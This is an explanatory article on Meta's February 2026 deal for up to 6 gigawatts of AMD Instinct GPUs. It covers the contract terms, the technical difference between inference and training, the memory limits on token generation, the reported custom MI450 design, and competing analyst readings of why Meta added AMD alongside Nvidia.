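# Why Meta bought AMD chips for inference in February 2026, and what the deal did for its choice of suppliers

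## The February 2026 announcements and what their terms mean

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, uses artificial intelligence (AI) to choose what billions of people see in those apps and to run chat assistants. Both jobs take a great many specialised chips, and in February 2026 Meta announced two long-term agreements for them. The first, on 17 February, was a partnership with Nvidia, the market leader. The second, on 24 February, was an agreement to install up to 6 gigawatts of graphics processing units (GPUs) from Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Nvidia's smaller rival. A gigawatt of GPUs is enough hardware to draw one billion watts of power.

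Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, said the AMD chips were for inference, which means running AI models rather than training them. He also linked the purchase to his long-term goal of "personal superintelligence" and to wanting more than one supplier.

### What Meta agreed to buy

The two agreements are hard to compare by size. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Meta and Nvidia spoke only of "millions" of GPUs. Meta and AMD gave a maximum in gigawatts but, as IT Brief UK noted, no number of chips.

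In its press release, AMD (2026) described a "multi-year, multi-generation" partnership in which Meta will buy successive generations of AMD's Instinct data-centre GPUs. The first gigawatt is to use a custom version of the MI450, the 2026 generation, with shipments starting in the second half of that year. AMD also gave Meta a warrant, a right to buy AMD shares at a fixed price once stated conditions are met.

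AMD's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice that American listed companies file after a major contract, describes a binding commitment by Meta to buy the first of the "up to" six gigawatts. It names no such commitment for the other five. Meta may buy through third parties acting for it. The contract amends a purchase agreement that the two companies signed in May 2023, so AMD was not a new supplier.

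On a conference call the same day (AMD, 2026), Mark Lipacis of the investment bank Evercore ISI asked whether Meta could opt out of later orders. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, replied that the agreement covered 6 gigawatts over five years and that "the first gigawatt is committed". She did not say what would happen if Meta stopped there. Su also said that Meta already had "hundreds of megawatts" of older AMD GPUs in use, so the committed gigawatt is larger than all the Instinct capacity Meta had taken until then.

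Neither company published a price. Jean Hu, AMD's finance chief, said on the call to expect revenue of "significant double digit billions of dollars per gigawatt". Chapman (2026), in *Meta signs AI chips deal that could go up to $100 billion*, reported that the whole agreement could be worth more than $100 billion, or about $17 billion a gigawatt if Meta buys all six gigawatts.

AMD has roughly kept to its schedule. In July it said that Helios, the rack system that houses the new GPUs, was in full production and would start shipping by the end of the third quarter (The Straits Times, *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production*, 2026). On 27 October AMD announced that Meta had installed its first Helios systems and was testing them, with broader deployment to follow "in the near future" (Dina, *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running*, 2026). At that point, nearly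 everything promised in the February agreement was still to come. Dina wrote that Meta "will deploy" the custom GPU, so the racks under test may not contain it.

### Training, inference and the hardware

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to calculate an output from an input. Training means computing those parameters from data, before anyone uses the model. The computer runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Training a leading model can occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks, and the GPUs have to exchange results constantly.

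Inference means running a finished model, with its parameters fixed, to answer a request or carry out a task. A model that writes text calculates one short piece at a time, adding each to what it has already written before calculating the next. A company pays for training each time it makes a model, but its inference costs rise with the number of users and how much they ask for.

Both kinds of work run mainly on GPUs. Engineers first designed these processors to draw the images in video games, which requires many small calculations at once. AI models need the same capability, since most of their arithmetic is multiplying large grids of numbers. A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor found in every computer, handles varied tasks in sequence. In an AI system, it fetches data, runs ordinary software and keeps the GPUs supplied with work. AMD sells CPUs for data centres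 under the name EPYC, and Meta has installed millions of them. The 6 gigawatts in the agreement refer to the GPUs.

A rack is the cabinet that holds this equipment. Builders of AI systems used to connect separate servers, each with eight GPUs. AMD explains in a technical introduction that the whole Helios rack works as a single computer, with 72 GPUs, 18 CPUs, the switches that connect them, and pipes for liquid cooling. Meta worked with AMD on the open standard for the cabinet, which is 1.2 metres wide.

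### How many chips make a gigawatt

A rack's power draw lets us estimate how many chips a gigawatt can run. StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios* puts a full Helios rack at 225 to 245 kilowatts, depending on its workload. One gigawatt is 1,000,000 kilowatts.

| Power per rack | Racks in one gigawatt | GPUs in one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 245 kW | 1,000,000 ÷ 245 ≈ 4,080 | 4,080 × 72 ≈ 294,000 |
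| 225 kW | 1,000,000 ÷ 225 ≈ 4,440 | 4,440 × 72 ≈ 320,000 |

The gigawatt Meta has committed to buy is about 300,000 GPUs in a little over 4,000 racks. At $17 billion a gigawatt, AMD would receive roughly $50,000 to $60,000 for each GPU and whatever else the price covers.

These estimates could be off. The power figure is for AMD's reference design with its standard MI455X GPU, and StorageReview warns that the racks customers install can differ significantly. Meta's custom chip may draw more or less power. The gigawatt may also cover cooling equipment and other loads outside the racks. If those took a tenth of it, the same calculation would give only 265,000 to 290,000 GPUs. Multiplying the original estimate by six gives a total of 1.8 to 1.9 million, which is even less certain because the later gigawatts will consist of chips that AMD has yet to release.

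One gigawatt could power hundreds of thousands of homes, according to *Why Meta is positioning itself as an AI infrastructure giant* (Goldman, 2026). Prometheus, a cluster of AI computers, is also on that scale. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes it as part of the infrastructure behind Muse, Meta's current family of models.

### Zuckerberg's three claims

Meta and AMD published the same statement from Zuckerberg. He said the aim of the partnership was to "deploy efficient inference compute and deliver personal superintelligence", and called it "an important step for Meta as we diversify our compute". ("Compute" is the industry's word for calculating capacity.) He makes three separate claims here, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

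The claim that the chips will be used for inference rests on one quotation from Zuckerberg. Apart from the name of one of Meta's own chips, the word "inference" appears nowhere else in the two announcements. AMD's release also said the partnership would speed up the "development and deployment" of AI models, and development would ordinarily include training. Zuckerberg did not explain "efficient", which could mean more answers per watt or more answers per dollar, and a chip can do well on one measure and less well on the other.

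The statement gives personal superintelligence as the purpose of the purchase, but Meta had given the same purpose for its Nvidia partnership a week earlier. In that announcement, Meta (2026) quoted Zuckerberg as saying that Nvidia's next platform would help "deliver personal superintelligence to everyone in the world", and said that the Nvidia hardware would serve both training and inference. The shared goal therefore cannot explain why Meta also wanted AMD as a supplier.

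In its own post about the AMD deal, Meta described its diversification as a "portfolio approach" that combines hardware from several suppliers with chips of its own design, the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA). Meta says this makes its infrastructure "more resilient and flexible". For resilience, Meta only needs to be able to get chips from AMD when Nvidia runs short or raises its prices, but for flexibility it also needs to be able to run a given piece of work on either company's hardware.

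### What "personal superintelligence" means

Zuckerberg set out a vision of "personal superintelligence for everyone" in a memo to staff on 30 June 2025, before either deal. In the same memo, he reorganised Meta's AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI. Goldman (2025) obtained the memo for *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* and noted that superintelligence has no agreed formal definition. People generally use the word for an intelligence that far exceeds human ability in virtually every field, from science to social skill.

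A month later, on 30 July, Zuckerberg explained what he meant by "personal" in a public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He described an AI that "knows us deeply, understands our goals, and can help us achieve them". People would use it largely through devices such as glasses, which can see what the wearer sees, hear what the wearer hears, and stay in use all day. He contrasted this with a view he attributed to others in the industry, that superintelligence should automate all valuable work centrally and leave people to live on a share of the output. In a later, much longer letter, quoted by PPC Land, he repeated the contrast and said that most other laboratories build AI for companies, governments and other institutions.

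The definition in Zuckerberg's 2025 letter describes whom the AI serves but sets no minimum level of ability, so no one could use the letter to check whether a given chip had helped to "deliver" such an AI. However, an assistant that follows each user through the day, for a public that Meta counts in billions, would need inference on a huge scale and almost without pause. That connects the phrase to the first of Zuckerberg's claims, although someone would have to train the model first. Meta's closest product to such an assistant is Muse, the personal AI agent it launched in September 2026, which shares its name with the models behind it.

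### Meta Compute

Meta assigned the AMD agreement to Meta Compute, an organisation that Zuckerberg had announced six weeks earlier, on 12 January 2026. Meta Compute oversees the company's data centres and supplier partnerships, according to a Reuters report in DZRH News' *Meta unveils 'Meta Compute' initiative to build AI infrastructure* (2026). Zuckerberg wrote at the time that Meta planned "tens of gigawatts this decade, and hundreds of gigawatts or more over time".

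Even if the "tens" of gigawatts in Meta's plans means only twenty, AMD's full 6 gigawatts would make up 30 per cent of the total, and the one gigawatt that Meta has committed to buy would make up 5 per cent. Meta would have to get most of its capacity elsewhere, whatever it thought of AMD's chips.

According to Goldman, Zuckerberg divided the work among three people. Santosh Janardhan, a long-serving Meta executive, stayed in charge of the technical side, including software, the company's own chips and the running of its data centres. Daniel Gross, a co-founder of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, took on long-range planning of how much computing power Meta will need, where to build it, and how to secure scarce chips and energy. Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's new president, was to work with governments on financing and building data centres. By November 2026, however, Janardhan was handing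 over to David Brown, a process due to last into early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Janardhan to Support Meta's Infrastructure Handover Through Q1 2027* (2026). Meta was by then forecasting capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026.

Outsiders disagreed about what the new organisation was for. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, told Goldman it was "kind of a head scratcher" because Meta was already building on this scale. He took it mainly as a message to investors and employees. Lane Dilg, a former head of infrastructure policy at OpenAI, thought Meta had begun to treat hardware as "an investment portfolio rather than simply a cost center". If Dilg is right, a second supplier of GPUs is partly a hedge, worth paying for even when its chips are no better than the first supplier's. The investor Michael Burry thought the whole direction was a mistake and predicted that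 Meta's return on invested capital would crash.

### Where readings of the deal differ

Accounts of why Meta bought from AMD divide on four questions:

- Will Meta use the AMD chips mainly for inference, as Zuckerberg said, or will it train models on them as well?
- How far does Meta still depend on Nvidia, with which it had signed up for millions of GPUs only a week before?
- Can Meta's engineers move work from one supplier's chips to another's at a cost low enough to make the choice a real one?
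- How much did AMD's offer of shares, rather than its hardware, persuade Meta to sign?

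## Meta's and AMD's case for a chip built around Meta's workloads

Meta and AMD argue that AI hardware works best when its designers know what it will run. In a July post about the partnership, AMD (2026) wrote that Meta needed more and more computing for training, inference, recommendation and new AI products for billions of people, and that each places different demands on the hardware. A company that buys one type of general-purpose GPU for everything pays for capabilities that some of its work never uses. At Meta's scale, even a small saving on each answer could justify a special design.

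The argument for a chip built around Meta's workloads holds for an AI assistant if Meta uses far more computing to run its models than to train them, and if running them puts demands on the hardware that a designer can plan for.

### Why running an assistant can outweigh training it

AI models read and write text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training text, while inference takes about two per parameter for each token the model reads or writes. Whatever the model's size, inference therefore overtakes training in total computation once the model has processed three times as many tokens for users as its training data contained.

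Suppose a company trains a model on 20 trillion tokens. Inference would match the compute used for training after 60 trillion tokens. If each user went through 10,000 tokens a day, a billion people would reach that total in six days, and ten million would take about 20 months. The companies' premise therefore depends heavily on how popular Meta's assistant becomes.

The calculation covers only one training run, and laboratories also train many experimental models that no customer uses. But some newer training methods have a model generate many trial answers and learn from the better ones. Generating those answers is the same work as inference, so a chip that is good at inference would help there too.

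Agents add to the load because one task takes many calls to the model, while a simple chat assistant answers a question in one. An agent asked to rearrange a trip might search for flights, read the results, check a calendar, compare hotels and fill in a form, with at least one call for each step. If a request takes twenty calls and each brings in 2,000 new tokens, the total is 40,000 tokens. AMD pointed out that agents also need more from CPUs, which run the agents' tools and code and manage their data.

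AMD's post gives no figures for how Meta splits its computing between training and inference. The premise is plausible for a product with Meta's usual audience, but the companies have not shown that Meta has reached that point.

### How a model produces an answer

When a request arrives, the model first processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill. The prompt contains the user's words and whatever the software adds, such as instructions, earlier messages or a document. The GPU has all the prompt's tokens at the start, so it can process them together.

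The model then generates its answer one token at a time, a stage called decode. It normally can't compute the tenth token before the ninth, because the ninth is part of the input for the tenth.

At each step, the model needs information about all the earlier tokens. It has already calculated two sets of numbers for each one, called keys and values. The keys help determine which earlier tokens matter for the next one, and the values carry the information the model takes from them. The GPU stores these numbers in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. Each user has a separate cache, which usually grows with the length of the conversation.

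A cache can save an agent a lot of processing. Without one, the travel agent above would process 2,000 tokens on its first call, 4,000 on its second and 40,000 on its twentieth, or 420,000 in all. If the GPU keeps the cache between calls, it processes only the 40,000 new tokens. But the cache then takes up memory for the whole task, including while the agent waits for a web page to load.

### Why memory limits decode

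A GPU keeps the model's parameters and the users' caches in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor in the same package. To produce one token for one user, the GPU has to move every parameter the model uses for that token, along with the user's cache, from HBM to the processor. The memory's bandwidth, or how much data it can deliver each second, therefore limits how fast the GPU can produce tokens.

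The MI455X, AMD's standard GPU for Helios, has 432 gigabytes (GB) of HBM and a peak bandwidth of 23,300 GB a second, according to AMD's technical introduction. An illustrative model with 100 billion active parameters, the ones it uses for each token, needs 100 GB to store them at one byte each. This example assumes for now that the model has no other parameters and that each user's cache takes 10 GB, which is realistic for a long document or working session.

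For a single user, the GPU reads 100 + 10 = 110 GB per token. With a memory bandwidth of 23,300 GB a second, the limit is 23,300 ÷ 110, or about 212 tokens a second. A real system would be slower, since no memory runs at its peak rate constantly. An earlier AMD brochure gave the bandwidth as 19.6 terabytes a second, which some press coverage still uses. That figure would lower the limit to 178 tokens a second.

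The arithmetic takes much less time than reading the parameters. At two operations per parameter, each token needs 200 billion operations. The MI455X can do about 20 million billion 8-bit operations a second at its peak, so it could finish them in 10 microseconds. Reading the parameters takes 4.3 milliseconds, about 430 times as long. With one user, the arithmetic units would spend nearly all their time waiting for data.

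A faster processor speeds up prefill, unlike decode, which needs faster memory. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the GPU can read each parameter once and use it for every token. Reading the parameters still takes 4.3 milliseconds, but the arithmetic now takes at least 100 milliseconds.

A GPU wastes less time in decode when it serves many users together. They all use the same parameters, so the GPU can read those once and calculate a token for each user. But each user's cache has to fit in memory too. After loading the model, the MI455X has 432 − 100 = 332 GB left, which is enough for 33 users.

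| Illustrative limits on one MI455X | 1 user | 33 users |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters read at each step | 100 GB | 100 GB |
| Caches read at each step | 10 GB | 330 GB |
| Tokens per second for each user | 212 | 54 |
| Tokens per second in total | 212 | about 1,790 |

Sharing the GPU raises its total output more than eightfold but cuts each user's speed by three quarters. Someone reading a chat answer would hardly mind, since 54 tokens a second is still faster than people read. An agent making twenty calls in a row would take up to four times as long. The company running the model has to choose between cheaper tokens and faster ones, and the best hardware depends on that choice.

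The result also depends on the size of the cache. At 1 GB per user, the same GPU could hold caches for 332 people. Model designers have found several ways to make caches smaller, so a chip designed around today's models could have the wrong amount of memory for later ones.

### Why Helios links 72 GPUs

Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides most of the parameters into groups and uses only a few for each token. This saves arithmetic, but the GPU still has to keep every group in memory in case the next token uses it. If the illustrative model had 400 billion parameters in total and used 100 billion of them for each token, it would leave 32 GB free on an MI455X, enough for only three users.

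Spreading one copy of the model over a whole rack solves most of this problem. The 72 GPUs in a Helios rack together have 31,104 GB of HBM. Storing the 400 GB model once leaves room for about 3,070 users, or 42 per GPU. A real system would fit fewer users because it keeps duplicates of some data. The GPUs would also have to exchange results at every step.

AMD designed the rack's internal network for that exchange. Helios has 12 switches, each connected directly to all 72 GPUs, so data can go from any GPU to any other through a single switch. Every pair of GPUs has an equally fast route, which makes it simpler to divide up the work.

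Nvidia's competing rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, also links 72 GPUs. *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Burke, 2026) compares the two racks. Brendan Burke is an analyst at Futurum, a research firm that has worked for many of the technology companies it covers. In the table, the Nvidia figures marked "about" are calculated from the percentage differences AMD published. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second, and a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes.

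| Peak figures for one rack | AMD Helios with MI455X | Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM capacity | 31 terabytes | 20.7 terabytes |
| HBM bandwidth | 1.7 petabytes a second | 1.6 petabytes a second |
| 4-bit arithmetic | 2.9 exaflops | about 2.5 exaflops (3.6 with sparsity) |
| Bandwidth between GPUs in the rack | 260 terabytes a second | about 260 terabytes a second |
| Bandwidth to other racks | 43 terabytes a second | about 29 terabytes a second |

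AMD and Nvidia can each claim faster arithmetic, depending on the measure. AMD compares its peak with Nvidia's "dense" figure, which counts every operation. Nvidia advertises 3.6 exaflops for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip gains speed by skipping some of the numbers. Burke expects the two companies to spend a year arguing from these different measures. For decode, though, memory matters more than arithmetic speed.

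Burke considers memory capacity the most defensible of AMD's advantages, because it determines how many users a rack can serve at once and how much text it can hold for each. The extra memory helps more if the operator accepts slower output for each user. With the illustrative 100 GB model, Nvidia's Rubin GPU, which has 288 GB of memory and about 22.2 terabytes a second of bandwidth, would have room for 18 users at 79 tokens a second each, or about 1,430 tokens a second in total. The MI455X produces 25 per cent more by serving 33 users at 54 tokens a second each. If each user must get 79 tokens a second, the MI455X can serve only 19, and its lead falls to about 7 per cent.

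AMD's extra memory would therefore help most with cheap, slower answers. It would also help with agents, because a GPU with spare memory can keep the caches of tasks that are waiting.

### AMD's claim of 30 per cent more tokens per dollar

In *AAI 2026* (2026), the press release for the launch of Helios on 23 July, AMD promised "up to 30% more tokens per dollar" than the leading competitor, or a cost per token up to 23 per cent lower.

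AMD's own performance laboratory estimated the figure, which is a comparison with the Vera Rubin NVL72. The estimate covers one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each request has about 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output. AMD combined results for low, medium and high "interactivity", the number of tokens each user receives per second.

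In a separate post, AMD (2026) said it had modelled the speed of Helios and compared it with modelled figures published by Nvidia. The dollar part of the claim also relies on projected hourly GPU costs, so a change in either company's prices would change the result even if both racks ran as fast as AMD expects. The test's long prompts create large caches, which favours the rack with more memory, so the test is fairly relevant to agents but less relevant to short questions.

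Burke thought customers were unlikely to see precisely these advantages. As of 24 July, no third party had published a benchmark of either rack. By early November AMD was shipping the MI455X in volume, and Su told analysts that customers were seeing "very strong performance" from their first Helios racks (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). Kovar reports no figures from Su to support this.

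AMD claims much larger gains over its own previous chip, the MI355X. According to Jon Peddie Research, AMD promises up to 34 times the token throughput and as little as one-eighteenth the cost per token. AMD based the throughput figure partly on measurements and used a different model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Memory bandwidth rose only 2.9-fold and peak arithmetic speed up to fourfold, so most of the gain must come from other changes, probably including the larger group of linked GPUs. If both claims describe the same test, AMD is assuming that an MI455X costs nearly twice as much per hour as an MI355X.

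The price of the hardware matters more to a buyer than the electricity bill. A Helios rack costs $5 million to $5.5 million, according to *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026). Spread over four years, $5.25 million comes to about $1.3 million a year. Running the rack at 235 kilowatts all year costs about $144,000 at an illustrative 7 cents a kilowatt-hour. Power still matters because a data centre can draw only a limited amount, so a rack that produces more tokens per watt lets the same building serve more people.

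### How AMD adapted the MI450 for Meta

None of these tests used the GPU that AMD is making for Meta. On AMD's conference call of 24 February, Tom O'Malley of Barclays asked what "custom" meant for this chip. Su replied that "there's no one chip that does it all". She said the companies had considered which of Meta's future workloads were the most important and had the highest volume, and worked back from those to a design, but she did not name the workloads.

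AMD could adapt a GPU for Meta because it builds its GPUs from chiplets, small pieces of silicon that each handle part of the chip's work. The standard MI455X has eight chiplets for arithmetic, two that hold fast temporary storage and connect to the memory, and two that link to the rest of the system. AMD joins them in one package with 12 stacks of HBM. Su called the chiplets "building block pieces" that AMD can configure in different ways, and said the changes for Meta extended to the circuit board and the whole system.

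Jean Hu, AMD's finance chief, added that the custom chip needed "no additional tape out". Tape-out is when engineers send a finished chip design to the factory. Each one is expensive, the factory takes months to return working chips, and any mistakes found in them can force the engineers to repeat the process. AMD avoided most of that cost and risk by reusing chiplets it was already making. Hu called the additional operating expense "quite minimal".

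Su contrasted this approach with a full application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip designed from the start for a narrow range of work. An ASIC can leave out everything its task doesn't need, but Su said it usually takes much longer to develop. The custom MI450 remains a programmable GPU and can use nearly all the software written for the standard version. AMD and Meta can also adjust the design with each generation, and Su said they were already working on the MI450's successor.

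This is a reasonable compromise for a company whose models change every few months, though it limits what Meta can gain. Combining existing chiplets in new ways can change the ratio of memory to compute, but it can't add a feature that none of the chiplets has.

Burke (2026) reported in *Will Meta's Customization of AMD GPUs Empower Personal Agents?* that AMD's managers gave a further reason for customisation in a briefing. Latency, the delay before a user gets a response, was a primary concern. AMD can adjust it through packaging and through the chip's instruction set, the basic operations a processor can perform. Adjusting the packaging is consistent with what Hu said on the call. New instructions would normally require new silicon, and so another tape-out, which suggests that AMD was describing what it could do in a later generation.

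Burke also thought Meta's portfolio approach could save money on personal agents, since Meta can send each kind of inference to whichever hardware runs it most cheaply. On this view, AMD can win Meta's business by offering good value on particular workloads, without having to beat Nvidia at training.

Meta and AMD have published very little that would let anyone test this. They have not disclosed the custom chip's memory size, bandwidth, number of compute chiplets, power draw, price, or performance on any of Meta's workloads.

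### What the custom chip may contain

The most detailed description of the custom MI450 comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. Its article *Meta’s Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset* (Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin, 2026) reported that the chip has half the compute silicon of the standard version and half as many stacks of HBM, each with eight layers of memory instead of 12. Tom's Hardware's *Meta to use custom AMD Instinct MI400 accelerators with 144GB of HBM4* relayed the report and put the total memory at 144 GB, a third of the MI455X's capacity.

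These numbers are consistent with each other. Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s Instinct MI455X* gives a capacity of 36 GB for each of the GPU's 12 stacks, which is 3 GB per layer. Six stacks of eight layers would hold 6 × 8 × 3 = 144 GB. The report also fits what Hu said about tape-out. The standard GPU has two linked chiplets that connect to memory, so AMD might be able to make the smaller version from roughly half of the usual parts.

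According to Ma and colleagues, Meta's engineers wanted this design for ranking and recommendation, the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Those systems keep large tables of numbers that represent users, posts and advertisements, and look up small, scattered pieces of them. CPUs, which use cheaper memory, do much of this work. Halving the GPU while keeping the same CPU doubles the CPU capacity available per unit of GPU computing. On the February call, Su referred to "highest volume workloads", which could describe ranking just as well as an assistant.

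The reported custom chip would be much less suitable for the illustrative model. Its memory bandwidth would be about 11.7 terabytes a second, assuming, as in the table, that each memory stack is as fast as on the MI455X.

| Illustrative limits for the 100 GB model | MI455X | Custom MI450, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Memory left for caches | 332 GB | 44 GB |
| Users on one GPU | 33 | 4 |
| Tokens per second for each user | 54 | 83 |
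| Tokens per second in total | about 1,790 | about 330 |

A single custom GPU would produce less than a fifth as many tokens as a standard one. The gap narrows if Meta spreads one copy of the model over a rack, because the parameters then take up very little of each GPU's memory. A rack of custom GPUs could then serve about 1,030 users at 81 tokens a second each, compared with 3,100 users at 54 on the standard rack. Its total output would be about half that of the standard rack.

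So the smaller chip is defensible even for an assistant. It has a third of the larger chip's memory but half its bandwidth, and would give each user faster answers. In an article on AMD's previous generation, SemiAnalysis itself argued that bandwidth matters far more than capacity once an operator spreads a model over many GPUs. Agents, which use CPUs heavily, might also benefit from the different balance.

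This would save money, though, only if a custom rack cost less than about half as much as a standard one. That looks difficult, because it would still need the CPUs, cabinet and cooling, and Ma and colleagues say it has the same number of switches. If a gigawatt costs $17 billion and runs 4,080 to 4,440 racks, Meta would pay $3.8 million to $4.2 million per rack, about three quarters of the price that Mujtaba reported for the standard version. This estimate is rough and probably too high, because smaller GPUs should draw less power, so a gigawatt would probably run more racks and each would cost Meta less.

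Tom's Hardware also points to the risk of buying specialised hardware. Meta could move a standard MI455X from recommendation to training or to an assistant when its needs changed, but the reported chip would be less useful outside its intended job. Ma and colleagues describe an earlier case, in which Meta ordered a special version of Nvidia's GB200 with one GPU for each CPU instead of two, also for recommendation. They calculate that it cost 14 per cent more to own and run than the standard system, while Meta's language-model teams had no use for the extra CPUs and memory. Meta bought the standard version of Nvidia's next generation.

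Meta's plans for its own chips also make it less likely that the reported design is for an assistant. The Decoder's *Meta unveils four generations of custom AI chips to cut inference costs* describes the first of the four, the MTIA 300, as a chip for ranking and recommendation. The later MTIA 450 and 500 are for generative inference. From the 450 to the 500, Meta plans to raise memory capacity by up to 80 per cent, bandwidth by 50 per cent and 4-bit arithmetic by 43 per cent, according to StorageReview. Meta is therefore increasing memory capacity fastest in its own chips for generating text, while the custom MI450 reportedly cuts memory capacity most.

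## How analysts and the press read the deal

Most outside commentary on the deal appeared within about a week of 24 February, five months before SemiAnalysis described the custom chip. Analysts and journalists knew little about the hardware, so they mostly asked why Meta wanted a second supplier. Some thought a second supplier would help Meta bargain with Nvidia, some thought AMD's chips suited inference, and some thought Meta was buying whatever it could get during a shortage. Others doubted that AMD could deliver, or that its chips would have sold without the shares. Several commentators held more than one of these views, and many work for firms that sell research or investment services.

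### A bargaining tool against Nvidia

On the day of the announcement, Carroll (2026) wrote in *Meta just signed a massive AMD chip deal*, for the news site Quartz, that the supply deal was in practice "a statement about leverage". On 4 March, Beatriz Valle, an analyst at the research firm GlobalData, similarly argued in *AMD and Meta’s Deal is One of the Most Significant AI Infrastructure* (Valle, 2026) that Meta gained "pricing leverage" and avoided complete dependence on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs.

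Nvidia's profit margin is the best argument for this view. In its *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the day after the AMD announcement, Nvidia reported a gross margin of 75 per cent. It can afford to cut prices, but has little reason to do so for a customer with no other supplier. The Next Platform guessed in *Some More Game Theory, This Time On The AMD-Meta Platforms Deal* (2026) that Meta's Nvidia agreement covered two to three million GPUs and was worth $110 billion to $167 billion. A 10 per cent discount on that would save Meta $11 billion to $17 billion. The upper figure is about what a gigawatt of AMD hardware costs, so the AMD contract could be worth signing even if AMD's chips were slightly worse than Nvidia's.

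The threat works only if Nvidia believes Meta could move more of its business to AMD. Burke thought the open rack standard made the threat more credible, because it kept Meta from relying on Nvidia for whole-system designs as well as GPUs. He suggested watching for Nvidia to lower its prices or offer customers its own shares.

On its February call, however, Nvidia forecast full-year margins in the mid-70s, so it was not planning large discounts. Meta also signed with Nvidia a week before it had an AMD contract to show, although Nvidia may well have known about the AMD talks.

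Dan Coatsworth of AJ Bell, an investment platform, gave a more modest explanation in Reuters' round-up of analysts on 24 February. He said large companies routinely buy from several suppliers to avoid depending too much on one. Meta could want that protection even if it didn't expect Nvidia to lower its prices.

### Nvidia for training, AMD for inference

Tom's Hardware's *Inside Meta and AMD's $100 billion deal* (2026), published on 25 February, predicted that Meta would use Nvidia's racks for the heaviest inference and for developing and training its most advanced models, and AMD's racks for other inference. The analyst Jon Peddie told the site that AMD would become "a major, if not primary, partner for specific AI inference workloads". He expected AMD's chips to handle live requests such as making stickers and editing images.

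Others reached the same conclusion within days. On Schwab Network, the broker Charles Schwab's media arm, Cory Johnson described training and inference as "two worlds" that often intertwine in the AI race (*AMD's $100B META Deal Shows 'Two Worlds' in Training & Inferencing*, 2026). Daniel Newman, the head of Futurum, wrote that AMD was "winning inference workloads" from Meta, according to Finviz's *AMD AI Roadmap 'Receipts' Are In*. His colleague Burke thought Zuckerberg chose the words "efficient inference compute" deliberately.

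The technical argument for this division is that decode depends heavily on memory, and the standard MI455X has 50% more memory than Nvidia's Rubin GPU. On the commercial side, Reuters' *AMD clinches second mega chip supply deal, this time with Meta* (2026) reported that industry analysts expected the market for inference hardware to be far larger than the market for training hardware. Constellation Research's *Meta to deploy AMD GPUs, CPUs and take stake in chipmaker* predicted that efficient inference would matter more as agents spread. It also compared Meta's approach with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which use Nvidia alongside other companies' chips.

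Tom's Hardware and Valle both relied on the now doubtful assumption that Meta had stopped competing to build the most advanced models, and Valle wrote that "this is where AMD steps in". Meta has since launched Muse, and in July Ma and colleagues thought Meta Superintelligence Labs had many of the ingredients to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. If Meta is training leading models again, using Nvidia chips only for training and AMD chips only for inference would send more of its money to Nvidia.

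Commentators also disagreed about whose business AMD was taking. Gil Luria of DA Davidson, an investment bank, told Reuters that Meta would probably keep buying most of its GPUs from Nvidia. He thought the loser was Broadcom, which helps Meta develop MTIA, because Meta had chosen AMD "instead of its home built chips". That is hard to reconcile with Meta's plans for four more generations of MTIA. Harlan Sur of JPMorgan expected customers to keep their own chip programmes separate from their GPU purchases, according to Webull, a broker's site. In the same Reuters round-up, Gadjo Sevilla of the research firm eMarketer said AMD's work with its customers was meant "to optimize AI training", whereas Zuckerberg had emphasised inference.

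The Next Platform estimated that if Meta bought all 6 gigawatts, AMD could get about 40 per cent of its spending on AI chips to the end of the decade, Nvidia 50 per cent, and MTIA and perhaps Google's chips the remaining 10. The site said it did the maths "on the back of a drink's napkin". It assumed 500,000 to 600,000 GPUs per gigawatt, nearly twice what the power draw of a Helios rack implies. The forecast also includes five gigawatts that Meta has not committed to buy. If Meta bought only the first gigawatt and its other spending matched the forecast, AMD's share would be about 10 per cent.

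### Nvidia's response

On the February call, Nvidia's executives disputed the idea that Meta needed another supplier for inference, though none of them mentioned AMD. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, said Meta was installing millions of Nvidia GPUs "for training and inference". Colette Kress, the finance chief, claimed that Nvidia offered the lowest cost per token and expected "pretty much every single customer" to buy Vera Rubin.

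The 35-fold drop in cost per token that she cited compared Nvidia's current racks with Hopper, its older generation, so it did not test that claim against AMD. Nvidia clearly intended to compete in inference, however, as it had licensed technology from the chip company Groq for inference with very short delays.

An analyst from Cantor Fitzgerald asked whether Nvidia would also start customising chips for particular customers or workloads. In his answer, Huang in effect criticised AMD's whole method. He said that moving data between pieces of silicon adds delay and uses power, so Nvidia divides its chips only when it has to. Competitors' chips, he said, were less effective as a result of these transfers. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has two large pieces for computing, while AMD builds the MI455X from a dozen chiplets.

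Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, offer some support for that conclusion but not for his explanation. They calculate that the MI455X contains much more silicon than Rubin, yet its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic is only 14 per cent higher. They attribute this to the design of AMD's processing units rather than the joins between chiplets. Operators care about the price of the finished GPU and how well it runs, and AMD can use more silicon if it accepts a lower profit.

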